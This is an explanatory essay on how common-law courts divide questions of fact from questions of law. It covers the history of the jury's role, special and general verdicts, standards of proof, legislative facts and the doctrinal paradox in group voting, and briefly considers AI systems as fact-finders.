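# Questions of Fact and Questions of Law: How Courts Divide Them, and What This Shows About AI Fact-Finders

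## Why courts separate questions of fact from questions of law

Courts in the common-law tradition, which began in England and spread to the United States, Canada and many other countries, divide the work of deciding a dispute among different people according to the kind of question. A question of fact is about what happened in this case, or what someone knew or intended, and the answer comes from evidence. A question of law is about what a legal rule requires, and the answer is the same for every case like it. This classification heavily affects who may answer a question, what they may consult, and whether anyone can correct them afterwards.

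A trial judge runs the hearing, rules on what evidence witnesses may give and states the law. A jury, traditionally twelve citizens without legal training, listens to the evidence and returns a verdict. Many trials have no jury, and in those the judge does both jobs. The losing side may go to an appeal court, where a panel of judges works from the written record of the trial and usually hears no witnesses. Lawyers call whoever decides the questions of fact, whether jury or judge, the fact-finder.

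### Three questions about one car crash

Suppose a driver comes round a bend on a wet evening and hits a cyclist, who sues him for her injuries. A bystander says the car was going 50 miles an hour, but the driver says 35. The car's speed is a question of fact. What care the law requires of drivers is a question of law, and the usual answer is the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. If the jury finds that the car was going 45, someone must still decide whether driving at that speed on that bend in the rain was careless. That is a mixed question, meaning a question of whether the facts as found meet a legal standard.

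Proctor (2024), in *Rethinking Legislative Facts*, borrows a three-part scheme from the legal scholars Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, in which a court declares the law, finds the facts and then applies the law to the facts. She argues that the third step involves more than combining the first two. Calling a driver negligent describes what he did and also judges how he should have acted. She treats the answer to a question of law as a kind of description too. A judge who tells the jury that drivers owe reasonable care is reporting which rule governs the dispute, whatever the judge thinks of that rule. On this account, much of the "ought" enters at the third step, the mixed question, which a simple contrast between law and fact leaves out. Proctor is writing mainly about statutes and the Constitution, though, and she concedes that declaring law and applying it are harder to tell apart in judge-made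 law, the source of most of the law of careless driving.

The table applies the usual conventions, as Proctor sets them out, to the crash.

| Kind of question | In the crash | Who usually answers | What they may consult | On appeal | Whom the answer binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | How fast was he driving? | The jury, or the judge if there is none | Only the evidence at trial | Deference, or no review at all | The parties |
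| Law | What care must a driver take? | The judge | Legal sources and the judge's own knowledge | A fresh decision | The parties, and often later courts |
| Mixed | Was that speed careless? | Usually the fact-finder, sometimes the judge | The findings and the rule | Varies | Usually the parties |

### How judges and juries came to divide the work

Lawyers often trace the division to a Latin maxim that judges do not answer questions of fact and jurors do not answer questions of law. The maxim is linked to Sir Edward Coke, the English judge whose *Institutes* appeared in the early seventeenth century. In *The Law-Finding Function of the American Jury* (1999), Harrington cites it to dispute the impression it gives of a settled constitutional arrangement, and the history mostly supports him.

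The case that did most to protect the jury's role arose in London in 1670. Two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, had preached to a crowd in Gracechurch Street, and the Crown charged them with unlawful assembly. The jury acquitted them. The trial court then fined each juror forty marks for acquitting against "full and manifest evidence" and against its direction on the law. It jailed those who would not pay, including Edward Bushell. In *Case of the Imprisonment of Edward Bushell*, Chief Justice Vaughan held that neither ground could justify the punishment.

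Vaughan argued that honest people can differ about the evidence. Two judges often draw opposite conclusions from the same legal authority, and two listeners may do the same with a witness. A juror swears to what he can infer by his own understanding, and he cannot rely on someone else's. Vaughan thought the accusation about the law barely made sense. A judge cannot say which rule decides a case until someone has settled the facts, so a proper direction is conditional, telling jurors to find for the plaintiff if they "find the fact thus". If a judge settled the facts himself and ordered the verdict to match, the jury would be "a troublesome delay".

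Vaughan also relied on a weaker argument, that jurors came from the neighborhood and might know things about the place or the witnesses that the judge did not. Harrington notes, citing the historian John Langbein, that juries had stopped working from their own knowledge long before 1670. But Vaughan's conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, because he also accepted that a judge and jury might honestly differ even if they had heard exactly the same evidence.

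Vaughan accepted Coke's maxim as literally true but saw that it settled little. When a jury gives a general verdict, saying only who wins or whether the defendant is guilty, it decides law and fact together, and nobody outside the jury room can separate them. The court plainly supplies the law only when the jury gives a special verdict, which reports just the facts. Stern stresses in *Between Local Knowledge and National Politics* that Vaughan's opinion nowhere defends a right of jurors to disregard the law if they dislike it.

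American juries claimed the power to decide the law, or something close to it. John Adams wrote in his diary that a juror had a duty to follow his own conscience even in "Direct opposition to the Direction of the Court". Thomas Jefferson reported that jurors usually left the law to the judges but decided it themselves where public liberty was at stake or the judges might be biased. Colonial procedure made this almost unavoidable, because a jury that heard several versions of the law had to choose one. Harrington describes benches of several judges, many without legal training, who could each instruct the jury and sometimes contradicted one another, while the lawyers also argued the law to the jurors.

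The most quoted statement of the old view comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *State of Georgia v. Brailsford, et al* (1794). Chief Justice John Jay told the jurors that juries are presumably the best judges of fact and courts the best judges of law, but that they still had a right to decide both. A later justice, Benjamin Curtis, doubted that the reporter had recorded Jay correctly, partly because the two halves of the charge conflict. They do conflict, but the practice of the time was inconsistent too.

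The Constitution, meanwhile, had come to protect juries' findings of fact from judges. The Seventh Amendment, in force since 1791, preserves jury trial in federal civil suits at common law worth more than twenty dollars. It also bars federal courts from re-examining a fact tried by a jury except according to "the rules of the common law". According to the Constitution Annotated's *Seventh Amendment* (2022), opponents of the original Constitution nearly stopped its ratification by attacking its lack of a guarantee of civil juries. Joseph Story, an early Supreme Court justice, thought this limit on re-examination "still more important" than the right to a jury trial, according to a Heritage Foundation essay. The amendment does not cover admiralty cases or claims that courts of equity traditionally heard without juries, and the Supreme Court has let Congress give some fact-finding to agencies,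 such as deciding whether an employer broke workplace safety rules.

Over the following century, judges regained the power to decide questions of law. Harrington finds that in civil cases the jury's power over law had all but disappeared by 1820, largely because judges began ordering new trials when juries ignored their instructions. He gives three causes for the change: merchants and lawyers wanted stable rules, the bench was becoming a trained profession, and jurors now came from a wider public and no longer shared one set of beliefs. The third cause suggests that good sense only partly explains the modern division, since judges were also troubled by verdicts at odds with their own views and experience.

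Criminal juries kept the power to decide questions of law for longer. They lost it in federal courts in *Sparf & Hansen v. U S* (1895), a murder case about the second mate of a ship called the *Hesper*. The jurors asked whether they could convict two sailors of manslaughter instead of murder. The trial judge told them that they were to decide whether there had been a criminal killing, but that nothing in the evidence could reduce such a killing below murder. Justice Harlan approved that instruction and held that jurors must take the law from the court and apply it to the facts as they find them. Justice Gray, dissenting with one colleague, argued that the trial court had not put a life-or-death case to the jury as the Constitution required.

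Even under Harlan's view, a criminal jury can ignore the law in the defendant's favor, although it has a duty not to. A judge may not order a jury to convict, and no court may set aside an acquittal, so nobody can enforce that duty.

### What the division is for

People defend the division on several grounds, and they do not all recommend the same arrangement.

One reason for the separation is knowledge, since the fact-finder saw the witnesses and the appeal court did not. In the leading Canadian case, *Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002), a passenger hurt in a car crash on a country road sued the municipality for failing to post warning signs. The trial judge found it partly liable, the provincial appeal court overturned him, and the Supreme Court of Canada allowed the passenger's appeal. *Housen v Nikolaisen* gives the usual reason for trusting the judge who heard the witnesses, which is that someone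 who has "lived with the case" may understand it far better than an appeal court, whose narrower view often depends on which rulings the parties challenge. Knowledge can also favor judges. The Constitution Annotated explains that the U.S. Supreme Court gave them the job of interpreting patents in 1996 partly by asking which decision-maker was "better positioned" to do it.

Jurors have no special expertise in how fast a reasonable person drives in the rain. The better argument for asking them concerns authority: the answer sets a standard for everyone's conduct, and ordinary people should have a say in it. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator, worried that judges drawn from a select class would unintentionally favour people of their own rank. This is a reason to give juries the mixed question, but it doesn't help much in deciding who can best work out the speed of a car.

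Equal treatment is a reason for judges, rather than juries, to decide questions of law. If each jury decided for itself what duty drivers owe, two identical crashes could end differently because the juries preferred different rules. Harlan warned that juries would "become a law unto themselves". He also quoted Curtis's reply to those who thought juries protected liberty better than judges. Curtis argued that judges must give public reasons and answer for them, and that the real test of a court is whether it will enforce an unpopular law in a hostile town. The argument from equal treatment is strong for rules stated in general terms but weaker for mixed questions, where the circumstances of each crash differ and perfect consistency may be impossible whoever decides.

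Courts also separate fact from law so that disputes end. If every higher court could retry a dispute from the beginning, the richer party could prolong it until its money ran out. The Heritage Foundation essay also points out that juries give no detailed reasons, so a reviewing court has little to review. Finality protects wrong findings as well as right ones, and the common law never made it absolute. English judges ordered new trials when a civil verdict went against the evidence.

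### Burden and standard of proof

Evidence often leaves a question of fact in doubt, and a court must decide anyway. The burden of proof determines who loses if the doubt remains. In the crash case the cyclist bears that burden, so if the jury cannot tell whether the driver was speeding, her claim fails to the extent that it depends on speeding. Harlan's opinion mentions an earlier murder case from the Indian Territory in which the court's jurisdiction depended on the victim's being white. The prosecution had to prove that he was, and if it offered no evidence on the point, the defendant was entitled to an instruction saying so.

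The standard of proof is how sure the fact-finder must be. Most civil claims need only be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a fact-finder thinks it 70 percent likely that the driver broke the speed limit, that is enough on this point in the cyclist's lawsuit but too little in a prosecution for speeding. Two courts could therefore hear the same witnesses and correctly reach opposite results.

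A standard of proof can be expressed as a probability threshold that depends on the harm of each possible error. Let *p* be the probability of guilt on the evidence, *W* the harm of convicting an innocent person and *A* the harm of acquitting a guilty one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W* for convicting and *pA* for acquitting, so convicting is less harmful only when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *A*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is roughly the civil standard. If a wrongful conviction is ten times worse, a ratio that Blackstone made famous, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, and jurors do not calculate. But the formula shows that a finding of "proved" always depends partly on a decision about which mistakes are worse, and the law makes that decision before the fact-finder hears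 any evidence.

### Facts about one case and facts about the world

Courts also need facts that aren't about the parties. Suppose a judge is considering a rule that drivers must always be able to stop within the distance they can see. Whether the rule is sensible depends on how far cars generally skid on wet roads. In 1942 Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, called such facts "legislative facts" because they help courts make law or policy. He called facts about the parties, such as how fast one of them was driving, "adjudicative facts".

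The distinction between adjudicative and legislative facts matters because courts follow different procedures for each. Under Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, a judge may accept an adjudicative fact without proof only if it is beyond reasonable dispute. The rule puts no such limit on legislative facts. Davis favored this approach because he thought the facts courts need when they develop the law are seldom indisputable. The drawback is that a judge may settle a contested claim about the world using sources that neither side has had a chance to challenge.

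Proctor thinks the category has done more harm than good, and her best evidence is a pair of death-penalty cases. In 1986 the Supreme Court doubted that it owed deference to a trial court's finding that juries without firm opponents of the death penalty convict more often. In 2015 it deferred to a finding that the drug midazolam would leave a prisoner unable to feel pain. Both findings concerned general facts about the world. Proctor proposes dropping the label and asking how the court uses the fact. If the fact is a premise for stating the rule, the court should treat it as part of a question of law. If the court applies the rule to the fact, it should treat it as a question of fact. So a judge decides whether the legislature has repealed a homicide statute, even though a repeal is a historical event, and a jury decides whether the defendant pulled the trigger. Her test is clearer than Davis's,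 at least where a court can distinguish stating the rule from applying it.

The same division suggests a way to use artificial intelligence. An AI system might review the evidence of the crash and report that the car was doing 45, that the road was wet and that the driver braked late, while people decided whether this was careless and what he should pay. If courts leave facts to whoever is best placed to know them, whether to trust an AI system with this job depends largely on its accuracy, which researchers can test. If the reason for having a human jury is its authority to judge other people's conduct, then people must keep the mixed question, and it matters a good deal whether they still decide it themselves when they start from findings written by a machine.

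## How verdict forms take the legal conclusion away from the jury

A court that wants a jury's findings without its legal conclusion can change what it asks the jury to write down. In the crash case, the jurors might announce only that the cyclist wins and how much money she gets. Or they might report the speed of the car and the state of the road, and leave a judge to work out who wins. American civil courts use both methods and a third that combines them.

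### The three forms

For a general verdict, the judge explains the law of careless driving and the burden of proof, and the jurors report only whether they find for the driver or the cyclist and, if for the cyclist, how much the driver must pay. The judge enters judgment on that verdict without learning how fast the jurors thought the car was going or whether they discussed its speed.

In federal civil trials, Rule 49(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge require a special verdict, which is a written finding on each issue of fact. The judge decides the wording, usually after the lawyers have proposed their own, and can either ask short questions or offer written findings for the jurors to adopt. The jurors answer without saying who wins. The judge then applies the law to their answers and enters judgment.

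Sometimes the judge leaves an important question off the verdict form. *A Consideration of the More Extended Use of the Special Verdict* (Driver, 1950) explains that under the older common-law practice, one missing fact could force a new trial, which gave judges a good reason to avoid special verdicts. Under Rule 49(a), a party who does not ask for the missing question before the jury retires gives up the right to a jury's answer, and the judge may supply one. If the judge does not, courts presume whatever finding would support the judgment. This avoids retrials, but the official findings can then include one that neither the jury nor the judge made.

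Rule 49(b) provides for the general verdict with questions. The jurors say who wins and also answer written questions on one or more issues of fact, so that the judge can check the verdict against the answers. Suppose the jurors find for the cyclist but also write that the driver was not negligent. The judge may enter judgment for the driver based on that answer, send the jurors back to reconsider, or order a new trial, but may not enter judgment on the verdict as it stands. If the answers also contradict one another, the judge may not enter any judgment and must either send the jurors back or order a new trial. Rule 49(a) has no such instructions for conflicting answers in a special verdict, and judges use their own discretion.

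Judges can also choose almost freely among the three forms. Thornburg (1998), in *The Power and the Process*, found no case of an appeal court reversing a trial judge for choosing the wrong one. Most federal civil juries still gave general verdicts when she wrote, although special verdicts were becoming more common.

### A special verdict for the crash

Suppose the driver argues that the cyclist was partly to blame because she had no rear light. A judge might give the jury this form:

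1. How fast was the driver going when he entered the bend?
2. Was the road wet?
3. Did the driver brake before he hit the cyclist?
4. Was the driver negligent in the speed at which he drove?
5. Did that negligence cause the cyclist's injuries?
6. Was the cyclist negligent in riding without a rear light?
7. If both were negligent, what percentage of the fault belongs to each?
8. What sum of money would compensate the cyclist for her injuries?

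Speed, rain and braking are questions of fact. Whether the driver was negligent is a mixed question of fact and law, which a special verdict was supposed to keep from the jury. But the jurors face the question of negligence again when they consider the cyclist's light, and to divide the fault by percentages they must also judge how bad each person's conduct was.

A real form would probably omit the speed, the rain and the braking. In *Special Verdicts Under the Federal Rules* (1940), Lipscomb describes how courts kept these forms short enough to manage by asking only about "ultimate" facts, those that settle a claim or a defense. Jurors were left to decide the "evidentiary" facts, the details that support the ultimate ones, without recording their answers. Under this practice, negligence counts as an ultimate fact, but a speed of 45 miles an hour usually does not. The rule therefore tends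 to remove questions of fact from the form and keep mixed questions of law and fact. Lipscomb described negligence as the product of applying a legal standard to simpler conclusions about conduct, and thought judges should let juries decide it when the law was not too difficult.

In the first federal case on the point under Rule 49(a), decided in 1939, a car owner had given his insurer a wrong address and misstated where he kept the car. After an accident, the insurer investigated and negotiated before trying to cancel the policy. The judge asked the jurors whether they found "as a matter of fact" that the insurer had waived the breach, meaning that it had knowingly given up its right to object. The insurer wanted the jury to say when its agent first learned where the car was kept. The judge refused, so the jury's only substantial finding was a legal conclusion, though the question called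 it a fact. Lipscomb thought that questions about what the insurer knew and intended would have worked better.

Splitting negligence into smaller questions helps a little. In a 1931 car case, *Fontaine v. Fontaine*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a single question about whether the driver's negligence caused the injuries. Wisconsin required ten jurors to agree, but jurors could have answered yes without any ten agreeing on whether the fault was his speed, his failure to keep a lookout or his handling of the car. Separate questions reveal such disagreements, but even the narrowest still contains the word "negligent", and they make verdict forms longer. The Texas Supreme Court demanded a separate question for each of five careless acts alleged against a night watchman killed by a hotel elevator. A Texas appeal judge then complained in 1932 that forms were growing "until it takes a Philadelphia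 lawyer on the jury" to complete them.

The judge in the crash case could leave the word "negligent" off the verdict form, ask the jury only about speed, rain and braking, and then decide whether the driver was careless. The jury would then report only facts, but the power to judge the driver's conduct would move from twelve citizens to one official. If the form instead asked whether the driver went "faster than a reasonable person would have driven", the jurors would keep that power, but only because they would be making the same judgment in plainer words.

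### From the jury's shield to the judge's tool

Medieval jurors wanted to avoid stating the legal conclusion, because even an honest mistake about the law could ruin them. Under a procedure called attaint, a second jury of twenty-four examined the first jury's verdict. If the second jury found the verdict false, the original jurors could go to prison and lose their goods, and the authorities could demolish their houses and plough up their meadows.

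In land disputes, juries often had to say whether there had been a "disseisin", a wrongful dispossession. In 1285, Parliament passed the Statute of Westminster II, which barred judges from making jurors pronounce on this, provided they reported truthfully what had been done. Jurors who chose to give the legal conclusion anyway did so "at their own peril". *Reaching a Verdict* (Sood, 2023) likens what followed to a game of hot potato, because judges did not want responsibility for the outcome either and at first resisted verdicts that stated only facts.

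By the late seventeenth century judges had become more confident, and they began ordering special verdicts when they expected a jury to disagree with them. The practice became politically controversial because a jury that reported only facts could no longer acquit a defendant it thought the Crown should not have prosecuted. Alexander Hamilton used the point in *The Federalist* when he warned of juries acting under judges who had already decided the accused was guilty.

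The best-known special verdict came in the English case of *Dudley and Stephens* in 1884. Two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a fellow crew member. Officials wanted a test case to deter such killings at sea, but the public admired the men, and an acquittal seemed likely. The judge had the jury state the facts and ask the court whether they amounted to murder. The court held that they did. According to a casebook that Sood cites, the trial judge may have written the jury's findings himself. If so, the jury lost control of the facts as well as the conclusion, because whoever words the findings can greatly influence the legal result.

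### Frank's attack on the general verdict and the replies to it

The modern case for special verdicts in civil trials owes most to Judge Jerome Frank's opinion in *Skidmore v. Baltimore & OR Co* (1948). A railroad worker had won $30,000 after his employer sent him to work under a car without clearing the snow and ice. The railroad complained that the trial judge had refused its request for a special verdict. Frank upheld the refusal because Rule 49 left the choice to the trial judge, but he used most of the opinion to urge trial judges to use special verdicts.

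Frank relied heavily on the law professor Edson Sunderland, who had compared the general verdict to the oracle at Delphi. Jurors may mistake the facts, misunderstand the law or apply it wrongly, and a general verdict conceals all three errors. Sunderland thought twelve people could "misunderstand more law in a minute" than a judge could explain in an hour. Yet appeal courts assume that jurors understood every word, so, as Frank pointed out, a small slip in the judge's instructions can force a second trial, at which another jury hears a corrected version that it may understand no better. With a special verdict, the judge has much less law to explain and so fewer chances to get it wrong.

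Defenders of the general verdict replied that its obscurity was useful. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore argued that general rules sometimes produce unjust results, and that a jury can quietly adjust the rule to fit the case so that a judge doesn't have to bend the law in public. Frank answered with the example of the old rule that a worker injured through a colleague's carelessness could not sue the employer. Many juries refused to apply it, and Frank suspected that judges kept this harsh rule partly because those refusals made repeal seem unnecessary. Meanwhile, workers whose juries obeyed the instructions lost their cases. He also doubted that most jurors who departed from the law knew they were doing so. Both points seem right, and they weaken Wigmore's argument considerably, because it depends on jurors understanding a rule and finding it unjust.

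Frank thought special verdicts were clearly better than general ones, but he acknowledged that in a simple case jurors can see which answers will help the side they favor. He also took seriously the view that a decision is a single reaction to all the evidence, which nobody can split into facts and law without making it artificial. Driver, a federal trial judge, also preferred special verdicts, and said that giving jurors full legal instructions felt like "a meaningless, childish ritual". But when he searched ten years of published decisions for signs that other trial judges were using Rule 49(a), he found only four from the trial courts. Two of those were from Texas, where state courts already used special verdicts routinely.

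In 1963, when the U.S. Supreme Court approved amendments to the civil rules, Justices Hugo Black and William O. Douglas issued a statement in opposition that called for abolishing Rule 49. They recalled the English jurors who had insisted on general verdicts "over the repeated commands of tyrannical judges" and gone to jail for it. They saw Rule 49 as another device for moving power from juries to judges. Their history concerns political prosecutions, and it applies less clearly to a judge who asks a jury why a railroad owes $30,000. Their claim about power is stronger, since a judge acting under Rule 49(b) may enter judgment for the party the jury voted against.

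Thornburg argues, without relying on tyranny, that the choice of verdict form affects the balance of power between judge and jury, between trial and appeal courts, and between plaintiffs and defendants. Trial lawyers commonly believe that narrow questions help defendants. The cyclist, for example, loses if the jury answers no on either negligence or causation. Separate votes can even produce a result that most of the jurors reject, a problem that voting theorists have studied. Thornburg wants clearer instructions but not narrower questions, and would keep the general verdict except in unusual cases, so that jurors can apply the law to the whole situation. Her remedy helps jurors who misunderstand the law, but it does much less to help an appeal court work out what the jurors found.

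### Whether jurors may know what their answers will do

Frank hoped that special verdicts would reduce prejudice, because jurors who do not know which answer helps which side have less reason to distort their answers. Some courts therefore forbid telling them. The clearest such rule is Minnesota's *Rule 49. Special Verdicts and Interrogatories*, which in ordinary cases bars the judge and the lawyers from informing the jury "of the effect of its answers on the outcome". Thornburg reports that federal courts disagree about whether jurors may know this effect.

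Minnesota makes an exception that would cover the crash case. When jurors divide fault between the parties, the judge must tell them how their percentages will affect recovery and must let the lawyers comment, unless the law or the facts are so unsettled or complex that this might mislead the jury. The exception makes sense because, under Minnesota law, a claimant who bears more of the fault than the defendant recovers nothing. Without an explanation, jurors who assign 51 percent of the fault to the cyclist might bar her claim while believing that she will still receive 49 percent of her losses.

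Not telling jurors the legal effect of their answers works only if they cannot guess it, and in a car crash case they mostly can. A juror who answers that the driver was negligent and caused the injuries knows roughly what will happen next. The rule is most effective where the legal effect is obscure, which is also where jurors are most likely to guess wrong. Minnesota's exception suggests that its rule-makers thought an informed jury was safer than a mistaken one, at least for the question that requires the most judgment.

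### Why criminal courts resist

Criminal courts have much less freedom to take the legal conclusion away from the jury. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution guarantees jury trial in serious state prosecutions. After that, a special verdict like the one in *Dudley and Stephens* became hard to defend, because the jury itself must decide whether the defendant is guilty.

In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), prosecutors accused Michael Gaudin of making false statements on federal loan documents. The offense required that the statements be "material", meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision. The trial judge treated materiality as a question of law and told the jurors that the statements were material. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the jury should have decided this. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that what Gaudin had said and what decision the agency was making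 were questions of purely historical fact. Whether the statements were material to that decision was a mixed question, because answering it required applying a legal standard to those facts, and Scalia concluded that the jury had to answer it too. A criminal jury must decide every element and draw the conclusion of guilt, so a judge cannot take the jury's factual findings and apply the law to them.

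A general verdict with questions avoids this objection, since the jury still says "guilty" or "not guilty". Most American courts accept that such a form is constitutional but discourage it. The leading authority is Chief Judge Aldrich's opinion in *United States v. Spock* (1969). The government had accused the pediatrician Benjamin Spock and others of conspiring to help young men resist the draft for the Vietnam War. The trial judge gave the jury ten yes-or-no questions along with the general verdict, and the jury convicted four defendants. The appeal court overturned the convictions. It said that jurors must be free "to look at more than logic", and held that the questions had prejudiced the defendants because "a reluctant juror" might answer each one against a defendant and feel bound to convict, even if that juror would have resisted convicting on the case as a whole.

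This freedom includes the power to acquit against the law, which lawyers call jury nullification. A jury can do this without admitting it if it says only "not guilty," but it would contradict itself if it had just written "yes" beside every element. In *United States v. Desmond* (1982), Judge Weis gave the jury's "historical power to acquit" as the reason for disfavoring special questions, though he let the conviction stand.

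Courts protect this power inconsistently. They generally forbid lawyers to mention it, and many judges tell jurors that they "must" convict if the prosecution proves its case. Sood argues in *What's So Special About General Verdicts?* that the general verdict may also hide convictions that the evidence does not support. One law professor who served on two juries found that his fellow jurors did not realize that each charge had elements, all of which the prosecution had to prove. At the fraud trial of the entrepreneur Elizabeth Holmes, the jurors, who convicted her on four of eleven counts, copied a worksheet that one of them had made by hand, listing what the prosecution had to prove on each count. In effect they wrote their own list of questions, which suggests that at least some jurors want the step-by-step help that the *Spock* court feared.

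Spain has gone further than any American court. Under its jury law of 1995, the judge draws up a list of factual propositions, and nine jurors vote on whether each is proved. Seven must agree on a fact that counts against the defendant, but five are enough for one in the defendant's favor. The jurors then vote on guilt and briefly explain which evidence persuaded them, and the judge writes the judgment and sets any sentence. In 1997 a jury in the Basque Country acquitted Mikel Otegi of murdering two police officers, and an appeal court annulled the acquittal because the jurors had not given adequate reasons. An American court could not accept that result. Requiring reasons lets courts review a jury's work, but it leaves jurors very little room to show mercy they cannot explain.

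### What lawyers, judges and potential jurors think

The *Spock* argument depends on the assumption that written questions hurt defendants. Between April 2019 and August 2020, Sood asked 1,622 people from ten groups with a stake in criminal trials whether they agreed. She calls the form in her survey a "special verdict", but respondents read that jurors would answer questions on each element and then still deliver a verdict of guilty or not guilty. The form is therefore closer to the general verdict with questions.

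Overall, 49 percent supported using this form in criminal trials and 26 percent opposed it. The table shows the support within each group and the share who expected the form to favor each side. The remaining respondents said the effect would depend on the case or that neither side would benefit.

| Group | Respondents | Support the form | Expect it to favor the defense | Expect it to favor the prosecution |
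|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 63 | 81% | 52% | 0% |
| Public defenders | 214 | 68% | 36% | 9% |
| Criminal science experts | 114 | 68% | 38% | 3% |
| Private defense attorneys | 260 | 65% | 46% | 9% |
| Citizens eligible for jury service | 136 | 60% | 53% | 12% |
| Civil law professors | 90 | 54% | 48% | 10% |
| Civil litigators | 71 | 51% | 61% | 5% |
| Criminal law professors | 122 | 50% | 38% | 9% |
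| Judges | 293 | 31% | 43% | 3% |
| Prosecutors | 259 | 30% | 51% | 3% |

Only 7 percent of all respondents shared the assumption behind *Spock* that the questions would help the prosecution. Prosecutors were the only group that opposed the form on average, and about half of them thought it would help the defense. Judges were divided. Those who had worked only as prosecutors tended to oppose the form, while those who had worked only as defense lawyers or only in civil litigation tended to support it. Professional interest may therefore explain some of the answers, but both prosecutors and defense lawyers thought the form was more likely to help the defense.

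The survey has limits as evidence about trials. Sood surveyed volunteers rather than a random sample, and she recruited the ordinary citizens through an online marketplace for small tasks. More importantly, 85 percent of the criminal litigators said they never or rarely encountered such verdicts in criminal cases. So most of them were predicting the effects of a form they had hardly seen in use, and their predictions need checking against experiments on how jurors behave.

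## How separate findings are combined into a verdict

When a jury returns a special verdict, the judge has to turn its answers into a result. The rule for combining the answers can change who wins, even when everyone agrees on the law and nobody has changed their mind about the facts. This can happen when several people answer the questions, or when one person answers them with some doubt.

### The doctrinal paradox

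Suppose three judges hear the cyclist's claim together. To win, she must prove that the driver was negligent and that his driving caused her injuries.

| | Was he negligent? | Did his driving cause her injuries? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on liability, the driver wins by two to one. If they vote on each element and then apply the law to the majority's answers, he loses. Every judge has reasoned correctly from his or her own findings. The results differ because the majorities on the two elements consist of different judges, and only Judge 1 belongs to both. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, call this the doctrinal paradox. They came across it while studying appeal courts, and their example is a contract dispute in which the judges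 disagree about whether there was a valid contract and whether anyone broke it.

With more elements, voting on each one separately can even produce a result that nobody supports. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. All agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, and the combined result favours a sacrifice that all three workers would vote against.

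A jury that must be unanimous avoids the paradox, because jurors who agree on every element also agree on the result. The paradox can still arise under a looser voting rule. Suppose a claim has five elements and the votes of ten of twelve jurors are enough to decide each one. If a different pair of jurors rejects each element, all five elements pass by ten votes to two, yet ten jurors think the claim should fail. A court could prevent this by requiring the same ten jurors to agree on every element.

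The paradox can also hurt the claimant. Suppose all three judges think the driver was careless but each blames a different fault, as the jurors in the Wisconsin car case might have done. All three vote yes if the court asks only whether the driver was negligent. But if it asks about each kind of carelessness separately, each gets only one yes vote, and the cyclist loses even though every judge thinks she should win.

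### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer voting method would remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that none can, if it has to meet some modest-looking conditions. They consider any method that takes each member's yes-or-no answers to a set of connected questions and produces answers for the group. The group has at least two members, and the questions include two separate propositions and whether both are true. The conditions on the method are these:

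- It works for every possible combination of answers, provided each member's own answers are logically coherent.
- It counts all members equally, so that swapping their names changes nothing.
- It treats all questions alike. The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and the same pattern of answers always has the same effect.

The group must also answer every question, never accept both a statement and its denial, and accept whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. No method satisfies all of these requirements.

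The table above is nearly enough to prove it. If all judges count equally and all questions are treated the same way, whether the group accepts a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. Exactly two judges accept that the driver was negligent, two accept that his driving caused the injuries, and two accept that these are not both true. The group must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has rejected "not both", so to be complete it must accept "both". But it then follows that the driver was negligent, which the group has rejected. List and Pettit extend the proof to larger groups by adding members whose answers offset one another.

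A court therefore has to give something up. It could let one judge decide for everyone. It could rely on the judges' views falling along a single spectrum, in which case majority voting gives consistent answers because the judge in the middle is always in the majority. It could also require a larger majority. List and Pettit report that the group's answers are sure to be consistent if each needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, where *k* is the number of questions, including the final one. In the jury example *k* is six, so ten votes out of twelve, which is exactly five-sixths, is not quite enough. But this method can leave some questions unanswered, which is a problem because a court has to decide who wins.

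The usual way to avoid this problem is for the group to vote on some of the questions and derive the rest, as a court does when it enters judgment on a special verdict. List and Pettit object that there is "no independent mark of priority" showing which questions should come first. A group could equally well keep its vote on the conclusion and revise one of its findings to fit. Kornhauser and Sager answer that in courts, unlike legislatures, legal doctrine identifies the elements. Doctrine does do this, and it fixes how each judge must reason from the elements to liability, but it doesn't settle whether the court should count votes on the elements or on liability.

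### Voting on the findings or on the result

The court might choose whichever vote is more accurate, but neither is more accurate in every case. Suppose each of the three judges has a 70 percent chance of being right about each element, and their errors are independent. If the driver really was negligent and really caused the injuries, voting on the elements holds him liable about 61 percent of the time, and voting on liability only about 49 percent. If just one element is true, voting on the elements wrongly holds him liable about 17 percent of the time, and voting on liability about 11 percent.

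This pattern holds whenever a claim requires every element. A judge who would find liability must accept every element, so a majority for liability guarantees a majority for each element, but majorities for each element do not guarantee a majority for liability. Kornhauser and Sager cite a proof by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that voting on the result is at least as good at avoiding wrongful findings of liability, and voting on each element is at least as good at avoiding wrongful failures to find it. The choice between the two methods depends partly on which mistake is worse.

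The difficulty also arises when no legal conclusion is involved. Kornhauser and Sager describe three experts who must advise on a drastic cut in car emissions. They agree that the cut is justified only if warming would otherwise be disastrous and new technology will not prevent it, and they disagree only about those predictions. The two ways of voting still give different answers. The policy depends on a larger question of fact, whether the community needs the cut to escape disaster, and an expert may have better grounds for her answer to that question than for her views on its parts. In such a case, they write, "it is fact all the way up", and there is no general reason to prefer small factual judgments to large ones.

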